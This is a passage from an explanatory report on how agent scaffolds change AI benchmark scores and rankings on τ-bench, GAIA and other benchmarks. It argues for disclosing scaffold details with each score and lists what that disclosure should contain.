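The estimates for models and scaffolds are almost equal, but the scaffold's interval runs from nearly zero to about twice the model's estimate, so these data can't show which matters more. The large interaction between tasks and scaffolds means that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks a model solves without changing the total much.

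The data have many gaps. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear in only one benchmark, and on USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues recommend covering more scaffolds. For ranking models on varied work, they also recommend more kinds of benchmark, and they project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

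### Shared and unequal shifts on τ-bench and GAIA

On τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a company's rules. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the benchmark's four scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. All three models scored lowest in ReAct. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all three models about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the models' ranking.

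The individual scores are too noisy to show much more. The largest difference between two scaffolds for one model was 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks, and noise in a single trial could account for 0.133, or two tasks. A four-task difference isn't significant under McNemar's test even if the two runs differ on no other task (*p* = 0.125). The order of the models also changed between scaffolds, but with so few tasks this is weak evidence of a real interaction between model and scaffold.

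Starace's experiment on GAIA gives much stronger evidence of interaction, because it covered many more questions, with up to three attempts at each. The effect of the scaffold differed between models (*p* < 0.0001), whether or not crashed runs were counted. Excluding those runs, the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct on the harder questions by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models, but by only about 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5. Neither of the last two gains was statistically significant.

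These unequal gains affect how the models compare. GPT-5.5 scored between roughly 76% and 82% in all three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 was well behind it in ReAct, at 56%, but slightly ahead in the three-role scaffold, at 84%. If crashed runs count as failures, Opus's three-role score is only about 70%, and it stays behind GPT-5.5.

Rankings may be more stable when the models are more varied. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable.

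### The case for mandatory disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody should compare models by their agent scores unless the scaffolds are public. Scores in different papers usually come from different scaffolds, so a reader may credit a model with a gain that came from the scaffold. Other researchers can't reproduce a score if the scaffold isn't public, and funders may put too much money into models and too little into scaffolds.

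They propose publishing a "harness card" with each score. It would describe the environment and limits, the tools, the handling of context, the control loop and its retries, the logs, the checks on the agent's work, and the agent's permissions. Researchers comparing models should use the same scaffold for all of them or vary the scaffold deliberately. The smallest valid experiment that varies the scaffold runs two models in each of two scaffolds and keeps everything else equal.

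Zhang and colleagues dispute the prediction that better models will soon make the scaffold unimportant. They say that developers have redesigned scaffolds as models improved but have not removed them. Dan and colleagues found that the choice among three finished scaffolds explained much less than the choice of model. This weakens the claim that the scaffold often matters more than the model, but not the case for disclosing the scaffold, since a reader can't know that a score came from such a scaffold unless the evaluator names it.

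Disclosure also has limits. Two cards show that two scores came from different set-ups, but not how many points the difference in set-up accounts for. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop a team from choosing whichever scaffold favours its model.

### One minimal scaffold, native scaffolds or several

A minimal scaffold shared by all models is cheap to run and easy to inspect. *Claw-Eval* (2026) argues for a shared scaffold without model-specific code, because commercial scaffolds change between releases and nobody can reproduce an old score after an update. A simple scaffold also doesn't necessarily lower scores. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models ran in mini-SWE-agent, Codex, OpenHands and Pi on 58 chains of coding requests. Every model scored at least as high in mini-SWE-agent as in the other three, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points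 higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex.

A shared scaffold also has to leave the important decisions to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give an extreme example from ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark. Its standard scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models made those decisions and the grader checked their data against the true records, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974. Both changes were needed to separate the models.

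But a minimal scaffold still favors models that have had practice with its interface. Mistral lost 116 tasks when it had only bash, which shows how large that effect can be. *Claw-Eval* reports that its tool interface rejected only 3.3% of calls across 14 models, and that several other models had fewer rejections than Claude. The models could therefore use the tools, but the tools may still have suited some models better than others.

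Native scaffolds test models as customers use them, with features that a common scaffold may lack, such as the retained reasoning that mattered so much on ARC-AGI-3. But if every model runs only in its own scaffold, a developer can raise its model's rank by improving the scaffold.

Running more than one scaffold, as ARC Prize now does, shows whether a ranking stays the same when the scaffold changes. Starace suggests that even one alternative is enough to show that a score depends heavily on the scaffold. But each additional scaffold costs money, and the evaluator's choice of scaffolds affects the result. A scaffold that is badly connected to the model would widen the spread of scores without revealing anything about the model.

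For ranking models, running two or three mature scaffolds of different designs on fewer tasks each is probably better value than running one scaffold on a very large set. Hardy and colleagues estimate that their nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000 to run in full, and that a balanced selection of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. Part of that saving could pay for running another scaffold.

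### What a reader needs beside an agent score

Whichever design an evaluator chooses, the published score should come with the following information:

- the exact model and its reasoning setting
- the scaffold's name and version, with any changes the evaluator made
- the tools, and whether the agent could reach the internet
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and context, and how many runs reached them
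- the number of attempts per task, and what chose the submitted one
- the version of the benchmark and its grader, and any tasks the evaluator dropped
- the number of runs that crashed or left nothing to grade, and whether they count as failures
- the number of reruns and the uncertainty in the score
- the cost per task, including cached tokens
- who ran the test, and whether they made the model or the scaffold
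- the same model's score in at least one other mature scaffold, if the score is meant to describe the model
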